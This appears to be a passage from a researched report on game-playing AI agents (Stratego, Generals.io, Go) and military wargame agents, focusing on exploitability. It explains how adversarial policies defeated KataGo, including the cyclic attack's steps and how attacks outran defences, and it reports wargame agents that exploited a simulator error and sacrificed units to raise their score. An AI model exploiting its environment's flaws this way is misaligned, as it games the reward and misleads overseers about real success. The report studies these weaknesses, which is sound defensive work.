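*Stratego Master* reports that DeepNash won 97.1% of 800 games against other programs. *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*, from The Decoder, reports that it won 42 of 50 games (84%) against human experts on Gravon, an online Stratego site, and in April 2022 it ranked third on the site. If the 50 games were independent, the result is consistent with a true win rate from about 71% to 93%. The opponents were strong but not the best in the world, and Sokota and colleagues say that DeepNash did not reach the level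 of top humans.

### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, a much stronger Stratego program, and reintroduced search. They first described Ataraxos in November 2025 in *Superhuman AI for Stratego*, and *Nature* published the work in October 2026.

One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and the two learn together through self-play. Early in training, a strong penalty keeps the policy close to random play while the updates are large. The developers then reduce both the penalty and the size of the updates. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the penalty too cautiously left the agent weak. Reducing it too fast brought quick gains but made play predictable, which held back further learning and often made the agent easy to exploit.

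Another network, the *belief network*, is trained on the finished agent's self-play games to predict the ranks of hidden pieces from what a player can see. Before each move, Ataraxos uses it to sample many plausible arrangements of the enemy's pieces. It simulates how candidate moves play out from these arrangements and shifts its move probabilities towards those that turn out well. In its main match, it simulated 1,000 lines of play to a depth of 40 moves, which took about 1.26 seconds per move.

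Ataraxos's main training run used 16 graphics processors for a week, and its belief network used four processors for another four days. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) reports a total cost of less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million to repeat DeepNash's training. Ataraxos needed about a thirtieth as many self-play games as DeepNash, so faster hardware explains only part of the saving.

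Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos played 20 games in July 2025 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion. Sokota and colleagues spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare between them. They paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, and told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play. He could therefore look for a weakness and keep using it. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four, a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win. In August, it won 38 of 40 games against people attending the world championship.

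Ataraxos is clearly a stronger program than DeepNash, but their results against humans are almost identical, at 85% and 84%, because they played different people. A buyer who compared only the percentages would miss most of the progress between 2022 and 2025.

The match against Niemeijer is also a better test of exploitability than most, because an expert knew that the policy was frozen and had time and a reason to attack it. Sokota and colleagues calculate a chance of less than 0.026% that Ataraxos would have done so well if it were no more likely to win than to lose. They add that this calculation treats the games as independent, although Niemeijer could change his approach between games. Twenty games are also few for finding a rare flaw, since a program that attacked a copy of the agent could play millions.

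Such a program might find a weakness in the belief network, which learned only from games in which both sides played Ataraxos's own policy. The search also assumes that both sides will keep playing that policy. Human players arrange and move their pieces differently, so the network's guesses about them could be badly wrong. To make the network more robust, Sokota and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The results suggest that this was enough for human opponents, but they don't show how Ataraxos would do against an opponent trained to mislead it.

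Fog of War chess, like Stratego, is a game with hidden information in which a program now beats the best humans. Players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. The program, Obscuro, proved significantly stronger than the best human players, largely because of new search methods described in *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026).

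### Generals.io

In Generals.io, both players move at once, every half second, whereas Stratego players take turns. Each player starts with a single base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells with mountains and neutral castles. Territory and castles produce troops, and a player wins by capturing the enemy's general. Players see only their own cells and those next to them, so they can hide an army and attack from behind.

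Players get some help that real commanders lack, because a public scoreboard always shows each player's exact troop and land totals. The agent's network takes in the enemy's totals for the last 512 turns, from which it can infer whether the enemy is expanding or saving up for an attack.

Straka and colleagues used an unusually simple training method, in which the agent played only against its current self, with no league, no human games and no reward except for winning or losing. An untrained agent that moves at random almost never finds the enemy's general, so they began training with the two generals 2 to 6 cells apart and increased the distance in stages, up to 17 to 28 cells. The learning algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which OpenAI had also used for Dota 2. PPO limits how far a single update can change the policy.

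Earlier work on the game had relied on human play, which has its own problems. Charles University's *Reinforcement learning* describes an agent that first learned to imitate recorded games. Many had idle players, so doing nothing was the most common action in the data, and the agent learned to do nothing. The developers had to filter the recordings to 16,320 active games with at least one strong player.

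Two additions improved the simple method. In each round of training, Straka and colleagues used only the quarter of moves whose value differed most from what the network expected, which doubled the number of rounds they could complete in a given time. They also deployed a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds instead of the latest version. From round 4,000 on, the averaged policy beat the latest one at every check, by an average of 65 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 59% of games. They suspect that the averaged policy retains good replies to styles of play that the latest version no longer meets in self-play. This resembles the averaging in fictitious play, but Robinson's proof does not apply because averaging parameters is not the same as averaging policies.

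The final run took seven days on four graphics processors and covered roughly 40 billion turns of play. A new simulator that can run more than 40 million turns a second on one processor made this practical. The other experiments that Straka and colleagues list used about four times as much computing time as the final run, so finding a method that works takes much more computing than one successful run.

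They then put the agent on the public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026, with the same frozen policy throughout. It played under two accounts to collect games faster, and won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%). These are its results against humans:

| Opponent | Won | Lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated below 80 | 306 | 40 | 88.4% |
| Rated 80–89 | 198 | 37 | 84.3% |
| Rated 90–99 | 263 | 67 | 79.7% |
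| Rated 100 or above | 110 | 48 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64.0% |

The last two rows show its record against the two highest-rated humans, counting games on all their accounts and including 15 games played after the two months. The community regards Mithraaaa as the best player of all time.

The agent also came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with its time on the ladder, by between 2.7 and 20.4 rating points. Straka and colleagues warn against counting these as ten independent tests. The site's displayed rating also favours frequent players, because it subtracts a margin for uncertainty that shrinks with each game. Straka and colleagues therefore recalculated everyone's rating from all 173,776 ranked games played in that period, and the agent came first under all six versions of the calculation.

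This first place is more certain under some assumptions than others. Under the version of Elo that gives recent games the most weight, there was a 25% chance that some other player was at least as strong. Under another rating system, the agent had at least a 97.7% chance of being the best among players with 100 or more games. That chance fell to between 65% and 72% when Straka and colleagues allowed for extra uncertainty about players who had been inactive.

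The direct matches are more convincing. A 189–67 record is very unlikely to be due to luck. The 32–18 result is weaker evidence because the lower confidence bound on the agent's win rate is only 51%.

### Did people learn to beat it?

The agent's policy was frozen while it played on the public ladder, so opponents could reuse any trick that worked. The strongest players had plenty of opportunity to find one, because the site publishes replays and Mithraaaa alone played the agent 249 times in two months.

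If they had found one, the agent's lead should have shrunk, but it grew from 2.7 points in the first weekly standings to 16.8 in the last. The lead may have grown because the two top humans were playing less, since neither was the runner-up in the last three weeks. In games after the two months, the agent won 12 of 15 against those two players, compared with 209 of 291 before. These results show no sign of a decline, but 15 games are too few to rule out a fairly large one.

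Among opponents who played at least 20 games, a player rated about 100 had the closest record, winning 9 of 21. This could be luck or the beginning of an effective counter-strategy, but 21 games are too few to tell which.

So the published results contain no clear evidence that humans learned to exploit the agent. This is only weak evidence that the agent has no exploitable flaw, because ladder players want to win games and raise their ratings, and few will spend weeks losing to one opponent to find its errors. Straka and colleagues report no attempt to train a program against the frozen agent, which would be a much harder test.

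There is some reason to train an adversarial policy against the new Generals.io agent. The developers of an earlier agent for the game found that self-play without extra rewards for land and troops converged to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The new agent also trains without those rewards. Straka and colleagues believe that much longer training makes them unnecessary, and the agent's record against humans supports this view. But training such a policy would explore strategies that humans don't try, and Straka and colleagues have released the training code and simulator needed to do it.

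### What a match record can and cannot support

A long record on a public ladder is good evidence of an agent's average strength because the opponents are numerous, the developers don't choose them, and nobody arranges the games in advance. But the average depends on who played. Two people account for a third of the Generals.io agent's rated games, so its overall win rate partly reflects how those two play.

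The record also applies only to the rules used in those games. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games in their simulator and compared the board with the real game's after each of nearly 3.9 million turns. They found no differences during play, though they left out two weekends when the ladder ran optional map features called lookouts and tunnels. Agents for such games therefore play the real game under the same rules as in the simulator, so we can't tell from their wins how an agent would behave if the two differed. Nobody has a reference engine for war, so a combat simulator can't be checked this way.

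Sokota and colleagues conclude that their approach makes practical AI possible for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". That condition is easy to meet for a board game but much harder for combat.

Some of the agents' advantage may come from speed. The Generals.io agent needs about 0.03 seconds on a laptop to choose a move, while a human has half a second to read the board, decide and enter an order, hundreds of times in a row. A match result doesn't separate better judgement from faster and more consistent execution. In a staff wargame where players have hours to decide, speed would help much less.

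The matches also leave out some of the obstacles between Go and a wargame. Combat in Stratego and Generals.io involves no chance, since the higher rank or the larger army wins. Chance alone is not a great barrier, as Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon very well in the 1990s. But a wargame combines chance with hidden information and hundreds of units, and the Stratego and Generals.io agents give orders to only one unit or stack at a time. AlphaStar came closer to a wargame in the number of units it handled, but it cost far more to train. All these agents also played only to win, so none of the matches tested how an agent behaves when the commander wants something other than victory.

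A good policy can still fail for reasons outside the game. The new Generals.io agent won 22 of 23 games against the earlier one, and Straka and colleagues attribute the single loss to a connection failure on their side. A connection failure counts as only one loss on a ladder, but it might matter much more in military use.

### A new policy for every game

Ataraxos is the name of several agents. Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to build a separate agent for Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with 8 pieces per player. That agent won all four of its 50-game series, against three of the four top-ranked humans. They also built agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with a separate implementation for each number of players from two to five, and for dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. The method worked across all these games, but the matches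 did not test whether the original Stratego policy could handle even the switch to Barrage, the smallest of the changes.

The Generals.io agent played every game on a new random map, so it could not have won by memorising positions. But the maps it trained on follow the same rules as those on the ladder, with the same range of sizes and the generals at least 17 steps apart. Its wins show that the policy works on new maps of the kind it trained on. The simulator supports team games and games with more than two players, but Straka and colleagues trained and tested the agent only in one-on-one games.

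Retraining for each new scenario was hardly practical when a run cost an estimated $250,000 or more, as AlphaZero's did. Training Ataraxos cost under $8,000, so retraining might now be practical, at least for a game as simple as Stratego. Testing against people is still slow. Niemeijer's 20 games took three weeks, longer than the 11 days it took to train Ataraxos and its belief network.

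## Experiments that attack superhuman Go agents

Niemeijer had only 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos. Researchers let an attacking program play about a million games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their results are the best controlled evidence that an agent can be superhuman on average and still lose nearly every game to an opponent trained with far less compute. KataGo played on the same board and under the same rules as in training, so only the change of opponent can explain the losses.

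KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest version available in mid-2022. Training it took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Without search, this version plays like a weak professional. They estimate that it overtakes the best humans at about 128 visits (positions examined per move), and that at 512 visits its Elo rating is more than 600 points above the top human's. A 600-point lead corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

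### What the attacker is allowed to do

An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to beat one particular agent by exploiting its errors, rather than by playing well in general. Gleave and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020, in games between simulated humanoid robots. Those robots performed below human level, so they may have lost only because they were not yet very good. Attacks on KataGo, a superhuman Go program, tested whether much greater skill removes the problem.

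In these experiments, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, the attacker can run the victim's network on any position and see its output, but cannot see or change its parameters. The victim's policy is frozen throughout. Anyone with a copy of a commercial or open-source program has this much access.

Beating KataGo would prove little if the adversary were just a stronger Go player that had trained for longer. To check for this, Wang and colleagues measured the computing time each attack needed and had people play against the adversaries. If amateurs lose to KataGo but beat an adversary that beats KataGo, the adversary must be exploiting a fault particular to KataGo.

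### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary against a frozen KataGo instead of through self-play. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

Wang and colleagues also changed the tree search. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as AlphaZero does, which is correct in self-play but wrong against KataGo. Whenever the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it uses KataGo's network to choose the move. This predicts KataGo perfectly if KataGo plays without search, and underestimates its strength otherwise. A more exact version repeats KataGo's whole search at each of these positions, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so they mostly used the simpler version.

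The adversary's network started from random parameters. A random player would lose every game to the final KataGo and learn little, so training began against early, weak versions. When the adversary's win rate passed a threshold of 50% or 75%, it moved on to a later version. After it passed the threshold against the last version, it played against that same network using increasing amounts of search. The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the final KataGo.

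Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time and used it on a private copy of AlphaZero. Their attack won 90% of games when the victim used no search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Nobody had tested that copy against people or KataGo, and Wang and colleagues' estimates of its strength range from roughly the level of a top-300 human player to slightly superhuman. KataGo's strength is much better established, and researchers could also test KataGo with far more search.

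### The passing attack

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are "dead", meaning that they could not have avoided capture, and remove them before counting. The rules for computer Go skip this step. An empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones, so a player who wants credit for an area must first capture any dead enemy stones inside it.

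The first adversary took one corner for itself and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo could have won easily by capturing the scattered stones, but it passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's.

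Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, and KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. In all 250, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its final move. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move from losing by 86.

KataGo's pass was an error under rules it had trained on. Some people suggested that it was following human etiquette, since a human would also pass with such a lead, but Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style play. The computer rules were also at least as common in its training as any other variant. An earlier KataGo network did even worse. Playing without search, it lost every game to a program that made random legal moves and passed when passing would win.

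Still, this attack no longer won once KataGo used a little search (32 visits). The adversary also lost all 1,000 test games when a simple rule barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result.

That rule introduced a new fault. In some positions, neither player can move in a certain area without losing stones there, so the right choice is to pass. The modified KataGo had to move instead, and so destroyed its own group. Another adversary learned to set up such positions repeatedly, although it lost to the unmodified program.

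### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure against the version of KataGo with the passing rule. The new adversary found a quite different weakness, and this one could still be exploited when KataGo used search.

Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attack has three stages:

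1. The adversary places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The adversary slowly builds a second wall around the outside of the ring.
3. The adversary fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which is usually enough to decide the game.

KataGo could escape at almost any time before the end, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring. In a game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began to surround the ring around move 74, and KataGo could still have saved it until move 189. Wang and colleagues judge that any human of KataGo's normal strength would easily have found the saving moves, and that someone who had played for a few months might have. Typically, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% for most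 of the game and collapsed just before the capture, often only one move before.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such networks cannot properly judge whether a group that loops back on itself is in danger. Wang and colleagues tested this by altering one or two stones to break the ring without changing the best move, which player was ahead or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, so the ring itself must affect the error. Such rings are very rare in normal games, so the mistake had seldom led to losses in self-play.

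The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, which put it far beyond human strength, the adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%). It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing rule, so the rule did not cause its wins. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and an earlier version trained with 7.6% as much won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. Most of the adversary's training computing went on running KataGo's search, since the adversary trained on about a million games and KataGo on 57 million.

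KataGo did better with much more search. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used one million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. With so few games, the true rate at ten million could be from about 58% to 84%, but it is clearly below 95.7%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so KataGo would need over four days to play its 100 moves in a 200-move game.

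More search corrects some of KataGo's individual mistakes but doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. They then took five such positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion. It chose a losing move in all five. The adversary had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, and by the end it was setting deeper traps. The average distance from KataGo's last chance to the capture rose from 6.4 moves in games against an earlier, low-search opponent to 8.4 in games at ten million visits.

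### Amateurs beat the adversary, and experts can copy it

A novice on the team beat both adversaries. Wang and colleagues also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and received a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search wrongly modeled its human opponents as KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a more accurate model would have helped much, since the attacks also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

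Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle even though KataGo is superhuman. Under Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top hypothesis, such cycles fade away among the strongest policies. The hypothesis may still hold for opponents that try to play well, but a Go program's rating does not predict its result against an opponent built to defeat it.

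A human can carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, a customised KataGo that other people ran. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code is private.

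The trained adversary itself transferred less well. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are remarkable for a beginner-level player, since the best humans almost never beat these programs, but they are far below 95.7%. Pelrine, who understood the weakness and could adapt, beat Leela Zero running at 100,000 visits.

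### Defences

KataGo ought to be a good candidate for an agent that can be made safe against such attacks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, point out that it is far better than any human, that each turn offers only a limited set of moves, and that the defenders already know which attack to prepare for. People can also explain the defence to a novice. Tseng and colleagues wanted an agent that makes no mistakes a person could easily correct and that nobody can reliably beat using little computing power. They tested three defences.

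**Training on examples of the attack.** In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. This is a form of *adversarial training*, in which an agent practises against the attacks it is meant to resist. Within months, the original adversary had almost stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

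Tseng and colleagues continued their attacks as Wu added more positions to KataGo's training. They report that further training of the adversary raised its win rate from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence. The win rate depends heavily on how much KataGo searches. Against the December 2023 network, a new cyclic adversary won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536.

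They also found an unrelated weakness by restarting training from an early adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. This adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. The position looks like a normal exchange in which KataGo would take one stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

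In February 2024, Wu added both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic adversary for another 293 V100 GPU-days, less than 1% of the total compute used to train the May network. It won 75% of games against that network at 4,096 visits, using a larger, more oblong ring. The added training had worked against the two attacks it included, but not against a variation that a human would treat in the same way.

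Tseng and colleagues next automated repeated rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the current adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds of defence, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had practised against, as long as it used a little search.

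A ninth adversary, trained against this final version, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary that had not taken part in the earlier rounds, to represent an outside attacker. After training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. So the nine rounds protected KataGo against new adversaries when it had time to search. It is uncertain whether this protection would last, because the original cyclic adversary also made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo at high visits.

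The defence also made KataGo weaker in direct play against the original version, which won 66% of their games at 4,096 visits each. An organisation that chose between the two by playing them against each other would therefore pick the original, which is more vulnerable to attack.

Training the adversaries in the nine rounds took 5,114 GPU-days, while training KataGo to resist them took 282. Learning to stop a known attack therefore takes much less compute than finding a new one. Tseng and colleagues think that a Go agent might become fully robust if it could train against enough different attacks, which would require a much more efficient way of finding them.

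KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that this could be why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go agent with a transformer, in which each patch of the board can directly use information from every other patch. They estimate that it reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits.

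The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer agent at 512 visits, although it had never played a transformer before. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The convolutional design is therefore not the cause of the vulnerability, or at least not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that always plays an equal with the same blind spots is unlikely to discover them. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

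This table summarizes the main results. It lists the compute used to train the original attack as 10% of KataGo's training compute instead of 14%, because Tseng and colleagues gave a higher estimate for KataGo than Wang and colleagues did.

| Victim | Attack | Attack's win rate, by victim's visits | Attacker's training as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million | 10% |
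| Trained on examples, Dec 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| Trained on examples, Dec 2023 | New cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Trained on examples, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New adversary | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

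The attack in the last row took a lot of compute relative to the transformer's training, which used only 563 GPU-days. The attacker's total includes all the compute used to train the original adversary. The extra training against the transformer took about 409 GPU-days.

These results apply to networks released up to May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing after that. They cite a 2024 experiment in which a hybrid of the two network types handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

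### Agents trained in leagues

If self-play causes the vulnerability, training against a varied population might help. Wang and colleagues suggested that AlphaStar's league and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a version of double oracle for neural networks, could be more robust. Zihan Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026), reports a direct test of both methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II.

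The experimenters trained agents with a league, PSRO, a neural version of fictitious play, and two simpler methods in which each side learns only against its current opponent. They then froze the best agent from each method and used PPO to train a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. If the two sides are evenly matched, such an opponent would win at most about half its games against an equilibrium policy.

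| Training method | Elo rating (left / right side) | Trained opponent's win rate (left / right side) |
|---|---|---|
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Current opponent only | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |

On the left side, the league agent is rated 600 points above the agent that trained only against its current opponent. But the trained opponent beat them almost equally often, with win rates of 94% and 96%, a difference that means little with three runs per method. League training, which also ran for many more steps, made the agent much stronger but barely less vulnerable to the trained opponent. A policy trained only against the game's built-in characters lost 99% of the time, and every other method did at least slightly better, except fictitious play on the left side.

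None of these agents was superhuman. The built-in characters beat most of them, and human players could beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment. According to Czarnecki and colleagues, cycles are most common at this middling level of skill, so we cannot infer from the experiment how often a specialised opponent would beat AlphaStar. But given this result, a developer cannot cite league training as evidence that an agent is hard to exploit.

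### How much of this applies to a wargame agent?

Wang and colleagues concede that Go agents could be unusually vulnerable, and some features of a wargame might make an attack harder. The cyclic attack takes more than a hundred moves to prepare, and it works because KataGo's replies are predictable. Chance in combat and incomplete information about the enemy could disrupt a plan that long, and an agent that randomises its actions would be harder to steer. But a wargame offers far more options each turn than Go, so an opponent could steer the agent into a larger number of unusual situations. Few wargame agents will also have trained on as many games as KataGo, which had played 57 million.

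A defender can make KataGo harder to attack by having it search more. When Tseng and colleagues trained their new adversary against the nine-round KataGo, going from 256 to 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times the computing. This protection will be hard to add to most wargame agents, because looking ahead in a detailed combat simulation is slow. If an agent in *Command* spent an hour on each of 100,000 decisions, one game would last more than 11 years. The DeepNash and Generals.io agents use no search. They resemble KataGo without search, and the least demanding attack on that version needed only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's own training. Search in an inaccurate combat simulation will also miss any dangers that the simulation leaves out.

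Another reply is that the attacker needs enormous access. The cyclic adversary played about a million training games, and its search consulted KataGo's network many times per move. An enemy without a copy of a military agent could not do this. Secrecy is therefore a real defence, and the low transfer rates of 3.5% and 6.1% suggest that it works well against an automated attack. It works less well against people who have studied a similar agent, as the FineArt case showed. A military agent built with a published method and trained in a commercial simulator could share weaknesses with public agents that anyone can study. Copies may also reach contractors, allies and training centres, and if the policy stays frozen, a single leaked copy is enough for an enemy to develop an attack.

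The owner has all the access that the attacker lacks and can run the same attack first, so it is reasonable to require an exploiter search before use. The owner should also keep searching after fixing the first weakness, because KataGo's ban on passing and its seeded positions both left others for the next adversary to find.

The strongest objection to these experiments is that real opponents rarely play this way. People had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. An agent that plays the enemy in an occasional staff wargame may likewise never meet anyone who tries to break it. The risk grows if the same officers play the same frozen agent many times and care about winning, since one who finds a trick can teach it to the rest. In war, the enemy has every reason to look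 for such a trick, so it would be unwise to rely on nobody finding one.

A planning staff can also create such an attack by accident. Suppose it has a frozen agent that plays the opposing force, and trains a second agent against it to find good courses of action for its own side. Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries the same way. The second agent is rewarded for beating that one opponent, so it will learn to exploit the opponent's errors if that is easier than finding a sound plan. The staff might then mistake a plan that wins 95% of its games for a discovery about warfare, when it works only because the simulated enemy doesn't respond to an encirclement that a junior officer would notice. Wang and colleagues recognised their adversary as a poor Go player only because they also had it play against people.

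## Agents trained in combat simulations

Many agents for combat simulations learned against one fixed opponent, as the adversaries in the KataGo experiments did. The opponent is usually a *script*, a program that follows prewritten rules. The developers then score the agent against the same script in the same kind of scenario. Almost nothing changes between training and test, so this is close to the easiest possible test. Agents have passed it in small scenarios and in larger ones that repeat a few starting positions, but a simple script beat them in the experiments where large scenarios differed from game to game.

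### One attack in two simulators

Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, trained two "artificial commanders" for the US Army's research laboratory. Both led TigerClaw, a brigade-sized attack in which the Blue side has to cross a dry riverbed with few crossing points, defeat the Red side and capture certain locations.

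The first version ran in StarCraft II. Goecks and colleagues gave the game's units military symbols, ranges and speeds, so that a siege tank stood for armour and a flying "Banshee" for aviation. They had to estimate how much damage each unit could inflict and absorb, and they aimed for a fight that would challenge both sides. An agent's win in that fight is therefore weak evidence that the attack would succeed with real weapons.

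The agent trained in 8,000 battles against the game's built-in, rule-based opponent, then fought 100 test battles. A human player fought ten battles against the same opponent. The agent scored slightly higher and lost fewer units, which supports the claim that it played about as well as that one person. Ten battles by one player are too few to support the paper's conclusion that such agents can significantly outperform humans.

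The second version ran in OpSim, a military planning simulator. Its agent trained in 212,000 battles, which took 44 hours on 39 parallel processes. Goecks and colleagues compared it with a rule-based commander that military experts had written from doctrine. Over 100 test battles, the agent lost an average of 0.4 units per battle and destroyed 8.4, while the rule-based commander lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. The agent did this by fighting only with its tanks and armoured infantry and keeping vulnerable units out of contact, a plan that a staff officer could recognise and check.

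In early experiments, an agent exploited a simulator error to drive armoured vehicles over terrain that was supposed to be impassable. Goecks and colleagues warn that developers often miss such exploits during training and discover them only when they study the finished policy. The agents also sacrificed units whenever this raised the final score. Penalising losses helps, but developers then have to decide how many units each objective is worth.

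### Red Force Response

The consultancy Frazer-Nash built a tool called Red Force Response for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A Blue commander enters a plan, and an agent playing Red looks for ways to defeat it. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool* reports tests in two simulators.

One of the two simulators was RET, an open-source program written by Frazer-Nash. In its scenario, Red aircraft have one simulated hour to stop Blue armour from capturing two bridges in an area of 200 by 100 km. The agent trained for 17,587 *episodes* (complete runs through the scenario) and then won 91% of its test runs, compared with 27% for a plan that a human user had written for Red. In the other simulator, *Command*, Red uses a frigate, six F-35 fighters and four howitzers to defend a stretch of coast against another frigate and 44 tanks. The agent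 won 85% of 500 test runs.

The *Command* agent received an extra reward for "curiosity". A second network predicted what would happen after each action, and the agent's reward was larger when the prediction was wrong, which drew it towards situations it had not yet explored. Agents trained on curiosity alone improved quickly but could not keep up a high win rate. Combining curiosity with rewards for military results worked better than either alone.

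In the *Command* scenario, Blue follows the same plan whatever Red does. This is reasonable if the commander wants to know how that plan might fail. But a real Blue commander would react once the attack began, so the 85% is not an estimate of Red's chances. The 27% in the other scenario is also easy to beat, because the agent could refine its plan over thousands of attempts while the human plan was fixed.

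The agents' plans may be their most useful output. Frazer-Nash's developers mapped where Red's fighters went in the RET scenario and found them gathered in the southwest, where they shot down the aircraft that Blue had sent to destroy a satellite ground station. The agent had learned that it won more often when the satellite kept reporting Blue's positions. It also held its aircraft at the edge of Blue's missile range until all those assigned to attack the air defences could strike together. The developers concede that a real Red commander might refuse some of the risks the agent took, but argue that Blue should be ready for them anyway.

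### How strong is the script?

A win rate against a script is hard to interpret without knowing how well the script plays. In *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Palma, Santos and Dias (2025) tested their agents against a very simple script called Goal Rush. It places its units at random, sends each towards the nearest objective, and attacks anything in the way with every unit available.

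Hex-and-counter wargames are board games in which cardboard units move across a map of hexagons. They often have hundreds of units and very long rulebooks. Palma and colleagues used simplified rules on a 5 × 5 map. In their hardest scenario, the terrain was random, and each side had two infantry units and later received one armoured unit. They trained the agents with AlphaZero's method, using only CPUs.

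These agents learned by self-play and had not trained against Goal Rush, which makes this test a little harder than the ones above. The agent played 250 games in each seat and won 93% when it moved first and 80% when it moved second. Without search, it won only about 60% in either seat, which means that much of its strength came from search. Search is possible here because a 5 × 5 board game is quick to simulate.

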